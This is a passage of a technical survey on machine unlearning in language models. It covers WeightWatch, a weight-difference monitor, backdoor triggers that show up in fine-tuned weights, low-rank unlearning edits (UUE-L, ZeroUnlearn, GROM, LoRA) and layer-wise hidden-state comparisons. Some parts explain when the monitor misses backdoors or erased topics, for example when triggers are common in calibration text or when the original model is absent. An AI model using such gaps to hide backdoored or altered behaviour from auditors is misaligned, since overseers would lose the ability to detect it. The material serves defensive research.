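Harry Potter stands out in the model that unlearned it, but fewer than 2% of the extreme conversations contain the name, so most of the monitored directions seem to reach their extremes on something else. The signal for Zephyr-RMU is much weaker. "Virus" appears almost three times as often in its extreme conversations as in those of the Harry Potter model, but "cooking" is more common than "virus" in both. An auditor who relied on keywords could easily miss biology as an erased topic, although the garbled replies would be hard to overlook.

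### Whether the flagged directions cause the forgetting

A flag shows that the hidden state points unusually far along $u_i$, but the weight change needn't be the reason. If $z$ is the input to the edited matrix, the edit adds $\Delta W z$ to the residual stream. The output directions are orthogonal, so the part of this along $u_i$ is exactly $\sigma_i v_i^{\top}z$, and

$$u_i^{\top}a=\sigma_i v_i^{\top}z+u_i^{\top}a_{\text{rest}}.$$

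$a_{\text{rest}}$ is everything else in the stream, including what the original weights and earlier blocks added. WeightWatch measures only the sum. Suppose a token's vector has length 10 and a component of 3 along $u_i$, so the cosine similarity is 0.30, and the highest value in calibration was 0.25. If the edit supplied 0.2 of that component and the rest of the stream supplied 2.8, WeightWatch would have flagged the token even without the edit.

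Recording the two terms separately would require no further training and would show whether the edit was active on the flagged text, but not whether later blocks relied on the edit to produce the forgetting.

Work on backdoors gives a reason for caution. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks the tokens in a small model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight difference in early layers acts on them. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top-ranked token was part of the secret phrase that triggers the backdoor. Yet after every weight used in the ranking was restored to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts containing the phrase. So a weight difference can contain a readable trace of the training data even in matrices whose changes aren't necessary for the behaviour.

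Some of the directions may also have little to do with the topic. Before correcting for this, Khilar found that the token rankings from two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model had a correlation of 0.78. Much of what the difference amplified was evidently a property of the original model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translate WeightWatch's directions into ranked lists of tokens, and also examine the matrices that read from the residual stream. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts but with normal answers. In some backdoored models, the trigger ranked first or second in the lists from the reading matrices, but it ranked just as high in the controls, which had no backdoor. The weights showed what the model had learned to read, but they weren't enough to identify what it did in response.

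The equivalent control for unlearning would be the original model after ordinary fine-tuning on the forget set. If its singular directions also flagged 91% of Harry Potter questions, the result would be evidence of training on Harry Potter text, not specifically of forgetting. This is a particular concern for the Harry Potter model because its unlearning consisted of fine-tuning on text about the books.

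Zhong and Raghunathan also found that suppressing such directions restored part of the erased performance in Zephyr-RMU, where 36% of completions were flagged, but mostly failed in the Harry Potter model, where 91% were. A high detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the forgetting depends on the monitored directions. Suppression gives better evidence of a causal role than detection does, though it concerns the hidden states and doesn't isolate the weight change.

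### Why RMU is the hardest to detect

Zhong and Raghunathan don't explain Zephyr-RMU's low rate. It is surprising because RMU's update is predicted to be rank-one, and a token whose hidden state came close to RMU's target vector would have a cosine similarity near 1 with that vector. Acting on hidden states can't be the explanation, since the circuit-breaker method does this too and had the highest rate of the three. A lack of traces in the activations can't explain it either, because *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* found learnable, low-dimensional traces of RMU unlearning there.

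Few hazardous questions probably failed to trigger the forgetting, because RMU removed more than four fifths of Zephyr's above-chance accuracy on WMDP's questions in both biosecurity and cybersecurity. If the monitor was tested on similar questions, the model must have failed on many that the monitor didn't flag.

RMU also leaves fewer useful directions to monitor. It edits only three layers, and the SVD returns arbitrary directions for every unchanged matrix, so at most 120 of the 1,160 monitored directions can come from the edit. This probably makes erased topics harder to detect, but a single good direction is enough to raise a flag.

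The calibration text seems a more likely cause. The filter for Zephyr-RMU removed hazardous material but allowed general educational text about biology and computer security. Judging by the West Nile example, RMU also affects harmless text on nearby subjects. One such conversation among 27,000 could widen a range enough to include the hazardous questions. Harry Potter is much easier to separate from other topics.

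A result on backdoors supports this explanation. WeightWatch flagged only 27% of triggered prompts in one model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", and Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low rate to how common those words were in the calibration text. When they trained a similar model with rarer triggers, WeightWatch flagged 53% of triggered prompts, although the rate for completions rose only from 67% to 70%. Removing all biology and computer security from the calibration text would test the explanation directly for RMU. If the explanation is right, the monitor should flag more hazardous questions, but also more harmless ones on the same subjects.

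### Limits of singular directions, and models without an original

In a summary for the forum LessWrong, *weight diff svd for llm monitoring*, Zhong and Raghunathan call their method coarse. It assumes that the SVD gives the right basis, it can't handle superposition, and it doesn't fully account for mechanisms. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Singular directions are orthogonal, so they can't match overlapping features one by one.

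A singular direction can mix topics even when the edit contains only two features. Suppose one feature responds to viruses and the other to malware, with equal size and unrelated inputs. They write along unit vectors $p$ and $q$, which are 60 degrees apart. The SVD returns the directions of $p+q$ and $p-q$, with singular values in the ratio 1.7 to 1. The cosine similarity of $p+q$ with both $p$ and $q$ is 0.87, so the direction with the larger singular value responds equally to both topics, and neither topic has its own direction.

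Ranking directions by size can also be misleading. In one backdoored model, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it was only the twelfth largest in its matrix. The cutoff of 20 was chosen empirically, and the published results don't show how changing it affects the detection of erased topics.

WeightWatch also needs the original model. With the original weights subtracted, it flagged at least 99% of completions with the trigger in all five backdoored models tested, with false positives below 1%. Zhong and Raghunathan then took the SVD of the fine-tuned matrices themselves. The monitor still flagged every completion with the trigger in two models, but only 45%, 43% and 7% in the other three. This was even though they had narrowed the ranges so far that it flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. They suspect that the random initial weights add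 noise that subtraction removes.

They didn't repeat this test on the unlearned models. It would probably work badly on Zephyr-RMU, because most of its matrices are identical to the original model's, so their largest singular directions contain no information about the unlearning.

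## Unlearning with edits restricted to low rank

Truncation tests part of an existing update. Some unlearning methods instead limit the rank of the edit in advance, or compute a small edit directly, so they test whether such an edit is sufficient. If an edit of rank $r$ makes the model forget as well as an unrestricted edit does, and does no more damage, then rank $r$ is enough for behavioural forgetting of that forget set.

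Raising the rank limit can't worsen the best achievable result, because every matrix of rank at most 16 also has rank at most 17. A successful rank-16 edit shows that rank 16 is enough to unlearn the forget set, but a failed one doesn't show that a higher rank is needed, because a better loss or starting point might have succeeded at the same rank. Finding the smallest sufficient rank would take a sweep over $r$, and the three newest methods discussed here, UUE-L, ZeroUnlearn and GROM, come without one.

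### A dense update against a capped one

The closest comparison is *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, UUE, inserts a square matrix after the MLP in several middle blocks. The matrix starts as the identity, and the method adds an update $E$ to it, so an MLP output $h$ becomes $(I+E)h$. Since $h=Wz$, where $W$ is the down-projection and $z$ is its input, changing $W$ by $\Delta W=EW$ would have the same effect. The rank of $\Delta W$ can't exceed that of $E$.

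A null-space constraint protects the retain set. Let the columns of $H_R$ be the MLP outputs for its tokens. An update with $EH_R=0$ would leave all of them unchanged, but this requires directions that the retain set never uses, and there may be none. Wang and colleagues therefore compute the eigenvectors of $H_RH_R^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the retain-set outputs along its eigenvector. They keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold $\gamma$, and let $N$ be the projection onto these directions. An update with $E=EN$ then satisfies

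$$\|EH_R\|_F\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|_F.$$

The constraint also limits forgetting, because a forget-set output with no component in the kept directions stays the same whatever the update.

For each forget-set token, the method finds a modified MLP output that makes the original answer more likely, and then pushes the real output towards its opposite. With the forget-set outputs in $H_F$ and the modified ones in $A_F$, the problem is

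$$\min_{E=EN}\;\|(I+E)H_F+A_F\|_F^2+\lambda\|E\|_F^2.$$

UUE solves this exactly for a dense $E$. The low-rank version, UUE-L, sets $E=QPN$, where $Q$ has $r$ columns and $P$ has $r$ rows, and trains $Q$ and $P$ by gradient descent.

For a model of width 4,096, a dense update has 16,777,216 coefficients per block, while a rank-16 update has 131,072. Wang and colleagues used rank 32 for their 7-billion-parameter models, which gives 262,144 coefficients per block. They used rank 16 for Phi-1.5B, which is half as wide. In both cases, UUE-L trains 1/64 as many coefficients as the dense update. The rank limit applies to each block separately, and they edited six blocks in Phi-1.5B and seven in each of the larger models.

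The table shows their TOFU results. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduces.

| Measure and model version | Phi-1.5B, 1% forgotten | Phi-1.5B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-set overlap, original | 0.953 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.973 |
| Forget-set overlap, UUE | 0.318 | 0.397 | 0.456 | 0.482 |
| Forget-set overlap, UUE-L | 0.399 | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.503 |
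| Forget-set overlap, retrained | 0.438 | 0.429 | 0.397 | 0.398 |
| Utility, original | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 0.634 |
| Utility, UUE | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.614 | 0.579 |
| Utility, UUE-L | 0.529 | 0.506 | 0.615 | 0.587 |
| Utility, retrained | 0.499 | 0.507 | 0.581 | 0.561 |

On Llama-2-7B, the two versions are nearly tied. On Phi-1.5B, the dense update lowers the overlap further, but to below the retrained model's level, and UUE-L ends up closer to that level. Utility is slightly higher with UUE-L in all four settings.

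Results on WMDP are similar. On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered biosecurity accuracy from 64% to 37% and UUE-L lowered it to 36%, while both lowered MMLU from 61% to 49%. On Phi-1.5B, UUE lowered biosecurity accuracy from 53% to 40% and MMLU from 44% to 42%, and UUE-L lowered them to 42% and 41%, respectively.

By these scores, a rank of 16 or 32 per block is enough to match the dense update. But the dense update is a modest standard. When the task is to forget 5% of the authors, TOFU's statistical test easily distinguishes both versions from the retrained model, with p-values below one in a million. Both beat RMU in this paper, but RMU does poorly there, scoring 41% on biosecurity and 42% on MMLU. Choi and colleagues' RMU runs on the same model reached 31% and 54%, although the MMLU figures may not be fully comparable because Wang and colleagues focused on subjects close to the hazardous ones.

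The rank of the dense update is also unknown. It can't exceed the number of directions that $N$ keeps, which the paper doesn't give. If only a few hundred eigenvalues fell below the threshold, the "dense" update would have fairly low rank. Changing the threshold made little difference to forgetting. On Phi-1.5B with 1% forgotten, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.001, which keeps fewer directions, raised forget-set overlap only from 0.318 to 0.332. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.1 left overlap nearly unchanged at 0.315 but lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504.

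Other choices mattered more than the rank. When Wang and colleagues kept the projection but used a loss that only pushed outputs away from $A_F$, overlap in the same setting was 0.710. Moving UUE's adapters from the middle blocks to the last six gave an overlap of 0.655. Moving them to the first six gave 0.392, but overlap on the retain set also fell, from 0.923 to 0.672. Removing the null-space projection clearly damaged utility for both UUE and UUE-L, so capping the rank at 16 was not enough by itself to protect the model's other knowledge.

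### ZeroUnlearn's projection

In *ZeroUnlearn*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) edit the down-projection directly in three middle layers. They treat knowledge as separate facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". For each fact, they record the activations of the MLP's hidden units at the last token of the subject, "Paris". These activations form the columns of $K_f$, and $M_f=WK_f$ contains the corresponding MLP outputs. They aim to replace those outputs with neutral ones, $M_n$, such as the output that leads the model to end its text.

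Their edit multiplies the old matrix, so that $W'=DW$. They first build a projection $P$ that removes every component along the columns of $M_f$. Then they set $D=P\tilde D$ and solve

$$\min_{\tilde D}\;\|P\tilde DWK_f-M_n\|_F^2+\|P\tilde DWK_0-WK_0\|_F^2+\|\tilde DW-W\|_F^2,$$

where $K_0$ holds activations from 100,000 samples of general text. The first term redirects the forgotten facts, the second preserves other outputs, and the third keeps the edit small.

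Lin and colleagues give the rank of $P$, which is almost full when there are few facts. The weight difference has a much lower rank. Substituting their solution and using $PM_f=0$ gives

$$\Delta W=-VV^{\top}W+PM_nM_f^{\top}S^{-1}W,$$

where the columns of $V$ are an orthonormal basis for the span of $M_f$, and $S=W(K_fK_f^{\top}+K_0K_0^{\top}+I)W^{\top}$. With $n$ facts, each term has rank at most $n$, so the whole update has rank at most $2n$. If all the facts share one neutral output, the second term has rank one and the limit is $n+1$.

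The first term removes up to $n$ output directions for every input, including text unrelated to the forgotten facts. Damage to other knowledge should therefore grow with the number of forgotten facts, and Lin and colleagues found that it did when they tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 on two collections of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE. In the table, "target" is how often the model still gives the original answer, and "neighbours" is its accuracy on related facts that it should keep. Perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts ordinary text better, comes from the CounterFact runs.

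| Facts to forget | Rank limit per matrix | CounterFact target | CounterFact neighbours | Perplexity | ZsRE target | ZsRE neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 0 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 12.9 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 13.1 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 13.1 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| 200 | 400 | 0.9 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 13.8 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
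| 1,000 | 2,000 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 20.5 |

On CounterFact, an edit of rank at most 20 in each of three matrices removed nearly all the answers to ten facts, with no visible harm to neighbouring facts. On ZsRE, the same procedure with the same rank limit removed only about a quarter of the target score. Increasing the number of facts from 10 to 1,000 lowered the ZsRE target score by another 4 points, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 8 points.

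The rank limit and the number of facts grow together, so the sweep doesn't show how much rank each forget set needs. A gradient-based variant that adds a matrix to $W$ has a rank limit of $n$ instead of $2n$. With 1,000 CounterFact facts, it lowered the target score to 0.0 with perplexity 13.1, so the closed-form edit's worse result at that size isn't due to too little rank.

Lin and colleagues also ran NPO on all the model's weights. With 50 CounterFact facts, the target score stayed at 16.4, compared with 0.4 for ZeroUnlearn. The low-rank edit removed more than the unrestricted one, but NPO removed so little that it is a poor baseline for judging how much rank forgetting needs.

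### GROM and an exactly rank-one edit

GROM, from Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *GROM*, also changes down-projections and needs no gradients. Let $X_f$ and $X_r$ hold the inputs to the down-projection on $s$ forget-set tokens and $r$ retain-set tokens. The method chooses in advance how each forget-set output should shift, puts these shifts in the columns of $D$, and solves

$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\frac{w_r}{r}\|\Delta W X_r\|_F^2+\frac{w_f}{s}\|\Delta W X_f-D\|_F^2+\mu\|\Delta W\|_F^2.$$

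The weights $w_r$ and $w_f$ balance retention against forgetting, and $\mu$ penalises large edits. The unique solution is

$$\Delta W=\frac{w_f}{s}\,DX_f^{\top}A^{-1},\qquad A=\frac{w_r}{r}X_rX_r^{\top}+\frac{w_f}{s}X_fX_f^{\top}+\mu I.$$

The rank of the edit therefore can't exceed the rank of $D$, which depends on the chosen shifts.

For WMDP, Batorski and colleagues use the same shift for every token, $c$ times a random unit vector $u$. The solution becomes

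$$\Delta W=\frac{w_fc}{s}\,u\Big(\sum_jx_j\Big)^{\top}A^{-1},$$

where $x_j$ are the columns of $X_f$. Apart from rounding when the weights are saved, this matrix has rank one. RMU's gradient is only approximately rank-one, because RMU also has to cancel whatever each hidden state already contains, whereas GROM just adds $cu$.

They made this edit in a single layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the weight difference for the whole model is one rank-one matrix, which can be described by two vectors with a total of 18,432 entries. Biosecurity accuracy fell from 73% to 29%, close to chance, and MMLU fell from 65% to 55%. In the same comparison, NPO lowered biosecurity accuracy to 27% and MMLU to 51%, while gradient difference lowered them to 27% and 26%. This is the strongest evidence here that low-rank edits are sufficient, since changing one direction in one matrix was enough on this benchmark.

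The edit evidently has to be made to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Editing the attention output matrix gave an average of the forgetting and utility scores of 0.62, almost as high as the 0.63 for the down-projection. Editing the query, value and up-projection matrices gave 0.46 to 0.48, hardly different from the original model's 0.46.

On TOFU and MUSE, GROM uses a different shift for each token, moving the output away from the direction that raises the score of the correct next token $g_j$. It scales this shift by $\max(0,1-q_r/q_f)$, where $q_r$ and $q_f$ are that token's relative frequencies in the retain and forget data, so tokens that are equally common in both are not shifted. The rank of $D$ is then at most the number of different tokens that GROM suppresses. This limit may not matter, because 2,048 such tokens would be enough to allow full rank in Llama-3.2-1B, so a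 closed-form edit is not necessarily low-rank.

Batorski and colleagues also ran ZeroUnlearn on TOFU, after converting the questions into single facts. The table shows results for the 7B chat version of Llama-2 on the 5% forget set and for Llama-3.2-1B on the 10% forget set. Probability is the average probability, adjusted for length, that the model gives to the answers it was meant to forget.

| Model version | Overlap, 5% | Probability, 5% | Utility, 5% | Overlap, 10% | Probability, 10% | Utility, 10% |
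|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Retrained | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| NPO | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| GROM | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.60 |

GROM preserves utility but suppresses the answers far more than retraining would. Batorski and colleagues rank methods by a score that rewards lower overlap without limit, so GROM scores higher than the retrained model (0.79 against 0.71 at 5%). If the goal were to match retraining, this extra suppression would count against GROM.

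The sweep over edit strength $\beta$ varies the edit's size separately from its rank. The shifts in $D$ are proportional to $\beta$, and $A$ doesn't depend on $D$, so in the first edited layer, changing $\beta$ rescales $\Delta W$ without changing its singular directions or rank. This is less exact in later layers, because GROM recomputes their inputs after each edit. The forgetting score in the table is one minus the average of overlap, probability and extraction strength on the 10% forget set.

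| Strength $\beta$ | 0 | 10 | 25 | 45 | 65 | 90 | 130 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Utility | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

At the chosen strength of 65, the edit makes the model forget nearly everything it was meant to forget, with little other damage, but the same edit made about three times as large ruins the model. Comparisons between ranks are therefore hard to interpret unless edit sizes are also matched or tuned separately.

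The comparison between different numbers of layers, the closest thing to a rank sweep in this work, has the same problem. On the 10% forget set, the combined score was 0.672 for one layer, 0.716 for two, 0.747 for five and 0.740 for eight. Editing five layers allows more total rank than editing one, but each layer also adds to the overall strength of the edit, and $\beta$ stayed the same. A single layer with a higher $\beta$ might have closed part of the gap.

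### LoRA with a better loss and starting point

An older LoRA experiment shows why a failed low-rank run is weak evidence that low-rank edits can't make a model forget. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LoRA at several ranks could make the smallest GPT-Neo model forget various sets of 32 memorised text sequences. With GD as the objective, ordinary LoRA didn't forget enough in 20 passes over the data. Training longer or raising the learning rate made the model forget, but damaged reasoning and dialogue much more than GD on all the weights did.

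Taken alone, this looks like evidence that forgetting needs a higher rank. But Cha and colleagues then kept LoRA and changed two other things. They replaced the GD forget term with an inverted hinge loss. For a token $x_t$ that the model should no longer predict, the loss is

$$1+p(x_t)-\max_{v\ne x_t}p(v),$$

where $p$ is the model's probability for the next token. Minimising it lowers the probability of $x_t$ and raises that of the likeliest alternative. The loss always lies between 0 and 2, so it can't fall indefinitely as GD's forget term can.

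The second change was to LoRA's starting values. LoRA normally starts with one random matrix and one zero matrix, and the new loss still needed many steps from there. Cha and colleagues used the squared gradients of the prediction loss to estimate which weights mattered more to the forget set than to the retain set. They then started the adapter from a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix that emphasised those weights. With both changes, LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning with GD.

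So the rank limit alone had not caused the failure. The result doesn't show that the limit is harmless, though, because the successful LoRA runs were trained with a better loss than the full fine-tuning they matched. This starting point also lets the weight change have a higher rank than the adapter. If the adapter starts at $B_0A_0$ and ends at $BA$, and the frozen matrix is $W-B_0A_0$, then $\Delta W=BA-B_0A_0$, which can have rank as high as $2r$. A LoRA rank of 16 would therefore allow a weight difference of rank up to 32.

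ReGLU, a 2026 method that Wang and colleagues describe in their survey of related work, also chooses LoRA's starting point, but bases it on the hidden states of the retain set. It then adds a penalty to the loss to steer the adapter's outputs away from the directions those states occupy. UUE-L protects the retain set in a similar way, but enforces its projection exactly.

### Suppressing answers and removing knowledge

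The rank-one edit on WMDP works so well partly because it doesn't have to treat the facts in the forget set separately, so one direction can be enough however many facts there are. For an input $x$, the edit adds $u$ multiplied by a single number, which the least-squares problem fits to be near $c$ on hazardous text and near 0 on general text. The edit is in effect a linear detector of biology-like text that adds a disturbance in a fixed direction. The detector may also respond to ordinary biology, which could explain some of the ten-point loss on MMLU. Scores for separate MMLU subjects would help to test this.

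GROM's experiment on ZsRE is an even clearer case of suppression. Batorski and colleagues edited only the output matrix, which converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They used one input for each of 50 facts, so the edit's rank was at most 50. On Llama-3.2-3B, the target score fell from 32.8 to 3.5, and to 4.2 on paraphrased questions, while the score for neighbouring facts stayed at 28. The transformer blocks were unchanged, so any prompt still produced the same hidden states before the output matrix, with whatever information they held about the forgotten facts.

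On the MUSE test with the Harry Potter books, GROM cut the score for verbatim recall from 99.6 to 2.4, well below the retrained model's 14.3. But the score for questions about the books fell only from 58.3 to 36.9, still above the retrained model's 28.9. The edit suppressed the wording more completely than the facts, so a rank that is enough for one measure may be too low for the other.

A successful low-rank edit also does not show that unrestricted unlearning uses the same directions, since capping the rank can lead training to a different solution. UUE and UUE-L would be a good pair for testing this because they share their projection and targets. One could truncate UUE's dense update to rank 32, compare its forgetting with UUE-L's at equal norm, and measure how much their singular directions overlap. If the truncated update caused much less forgetting, UUE-L's success would show only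 that a different, low-rank solution exists.

### Whether larger forget sets need a higher rank

The two TOFU settings for UUE-L offer a little evidence about whether a larger forget set needs higher-rank edits. The forget set grows from 40 questions about two authors to 200 about ten, while the rank cap stays the same. If the larger set needed more rank than the cap allowed, UUE-L should have fallen further behind UUE. On Phi-1.5B, its disadvantage in forget-set overlap shrank from 0.08 to 0.05, while on Llama-2-7B it went from 0.01 ahead to 0.02 behind. These changes are too small to show a trend, since no repeated runs are reported. Even the larger forget set is not very varied, because its questions are phrased similarly and cover only ten authors.

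GROM's per-example measurements don't indicate an edit's rank, because an edit of any rank can depend on many examples. Batorski and colleagues calculated how much the edit would change if they left out one example. The largest change fell from 17% of the edit's norm with 40 examples to 4% with 400. An edit that depends a little on each of hundreds of examples could easily have high rank. But the largest change was also about 4% when they used the single shared shift from WMDP with 400 examples, and that edit has rank one.

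A direct test of whether larger forget sets need higher-rank updates would vary the size of the forget set and the rank cap independently. For each forget set, one would train updates of rank 1, 2, 4 and so on to find the smallest rank that achieves, say, 95% of the unrestricted update's forgetting at the same utility. Each rank would need its own learning rate and several starting points, because poor optimisation could otherwise be mistaken for too low a rank.

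The effects of the forget set's size and variety would also need to be tested separately. One forget set could have twenty questions about one author, and another could have one question about each of twenty authors. If only the second set needed a higher rank, variety would be the likelier cause. The test should also include authors the model was supposed to remember. Otherwise, a rank-one edit that made the model forget every TOFU author would pass on any forget set, and the test would never show a need for higher rank.

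## Hidden states and restored weights, layer by layer

GROM's edit for WMDP changes a single matrix, so it is clear which layer causes the forgetting, but fine-tuning all the weights with GD or NPO changes every layer. To find the layers responsible in that case, some researchers have compared the hidden states of the original and unlearned models, while others have restored parts of the original model to see whether the answers return.

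Comparing hidden states is harder than it looks because each layer inherits changes from earlier layers. Let $h_\ell$ be the original model's residual stream after layer $\ell$, and let $F_\ell$ be what that layer adds, so that $h_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$. With primes for the unlearned model, the difference $d_\ell = h'_\ell-h_\ell$ is

$$d_\ell = d_{\ell-1}+\big[F'_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})-F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})\big]+\big[F_\ell(h'_{\ell-1})-F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big].$$

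Only the first bracket comes from the layer's own weight change. The rest is the shift in the layer's input, plus the original layer's response to that shift. A large difference at layer 25 could therefore come entirely from weight changes in layer 5.

For example, when RMU targets layer 7, it changes weights only in layers 5 to 7, but the hidden states can differ from layer 5 through to the output. Copying the original model's hidden states for every token into the unlearned model after layer 7, or after any later layer such as layer 20, would restore the answer completely, because RMU leaves the weights after layer 7 unchanged.

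### Principal components, CKA and reversible forgetting

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for changes in hidden states that would predict whether forgetting lasts. In their main experiments, they gave models up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, using computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, then briefly trained each model on the forgotten data. They call forgetting reversible if accuracy on the forget set returns, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruined accuracy on the retain set.

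Two of their measures use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA similarity is the cosine similarity between the first such direction in the original model's hidden states and the first in the unlearned model's, at the same layer. The mean PCA distance measures how far the average hidden state moves. If $\Delta p_\ell$ and $\Delta q_\ell$ are its movements along the original model's first two components at layer $\ell$, and there are $L$ layers, the distance is

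$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sqrt{\Delta p_\ell^2+\Delta q_\ell^2}.$$

Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the two models arrange the same inputs relative to each other. Let each row of $X$ be the original model's hidden state for one input, and each row of $Y$ the unlearned model's, with the average row subtracted from each matrix. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ then measure the similarity of every pair of inputs, and

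$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 if the two arrangements match, even if one is a rotated, shifted or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. A value near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

CKA and PCA distance can both miss forgetting. If unlearning adds the same vector to the hidden state of every forget-set input, CKA on those inputs remains exactly 1. PCA distance captures only the part of the shift that lies in the plane of the first two principal components. In a 4,096-dimensional space, a shift in a random direction typically has only about 2% of its length in that plane.

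Xu and colleagues also offer a theory of why some forgetting is reversible. They write each unlearned weight matrix as the original matrix $W_i$ plus a perturbation $E_i$. For two layers without nonlinearities, the change in the output comes from

$$(W_2+E_2)(W_1+E_1)-W_2W_1=W_2E_1+E_2W_1+E_2E_1.$$

The first two terms each involve a change in one layer, and the last combines both changes. Xu and colleagues argue that the one-layer terms dominate when updates are small or confined to a few layers. Accuracy can then fall sharply, particularly if the change is close to the output, while most internal features remain. Large updates in many layers make the combined terms more important, and Xu and colleagues expect lasting damage in that case.

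Suppose each of 32 layers can change the size of its output by at most 1%. The one-layer terms can change the final output by at most 32%, and the terms that combine changes from several layers can add at most another 5.5%. If each layer can change its output by up to 10%, these limits rise to 320% and about 1,700%. Real transformers have residual connections and nonlinearities, so these numbers only illustrate the argument. The theory explains why large updates can have disproportionate effects, but not why those effects should be harder to reverse.

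For a single unlearning request, gradient ascent on Yi-6B lowered forget-set accuracy from 79% to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. PCA similarity and CKA stayed near 1 in all layers, with PCA similarity dipping slightly only in the early and final layers. Xu and colleagues class this as non-catastrophic forgetting, although gradient ascent also lowered retain-set accuracy by 11 to 16 points.

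With 100 requests, the PCA distance separated reversible from irreversible forgetting when the model and method stayed the same, but it worked much less well across models and methods. The table gives percent accuracy on the forget set.

| Model and method | Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 9.6 | 80.8 |
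| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 11.5 | 80.0 |
| Yi-6B, gradient ascent | $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.05 | 133.2 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 0.0 | 2.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 33.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NPO | $6\times10^{-5}$ | 20.6 | 1.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, gradient ascent | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 48.4 | 40.4 | 77.0 |

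On Llama, NPO moved the hidden states half as far as gradient ascent at the lower rate, yet much less of the accuracy came back. Qwen recovered after its hidden states moved a distance of 40, while Llama did not recover after a distance of 34. This mismatch may arise partly because the distance is not divided by the size of the hidden states. It therefore depends on each model's scale, and layers with large hidden states can dominate the average.

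In the irreversible Yi-6B run, hidden states moved almost as far on the retain set (121) as on the forget set (133), so the unlearning had damaged the model generally. Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, selective forgetting with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. It lowered forget-set accuracy from 79% to 38%, and further training on retain-set data raised this only to 47%. WAGLE's PCA distance on the forget set was 11.8, about the same as for the gradient-ascent run that recovered fully after training on the forgotten data. Whether forgetting counts as irreversible therefore seems to depend on the relearning data as well as on the hidden states.

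### Later layers in a multilingual study

Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, found that hidden states shifted most near the output. They translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and taught its facts to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They then used DPO to make the models prefer refusals such as "I don't know" when asked about 1% of the dataset's fictitious authors. For each question, they used cosine similarity to compare the hidden state of the prompt's last token before and after unlearning. In Qwen, the similarity stayed high through the early and middle layers and fell mainly in the later ones.

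The researchers conclude that unlearning acts mostly in late layers, where the model turns an internal representation shared between languages into the words of one language. However, shifts can accumulate across layers, so similarity might fall with depth even if every layer contributed equally. The choice of token matters too. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to write the first word of its reply, so an unlearned model that is about to refuse must have a different state there by the final layer, wherever the weights responsible for the refusal are.

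Their behavioural results are also hard to reconcile with a change that affects only how the model produces words in one language. When Qwen had learned the authors in Turkish, it answered 99% of the forget-set questions correctly in Turkish but only 11% in English, as judged by a model that compares meanings. Unlearning the English versions lowered the Turkish score by 55 points. The refusal must therefore depend on something that English and Turkish questions have in common. The weight change could still be in late layers, but those layers would have to use this shared information.

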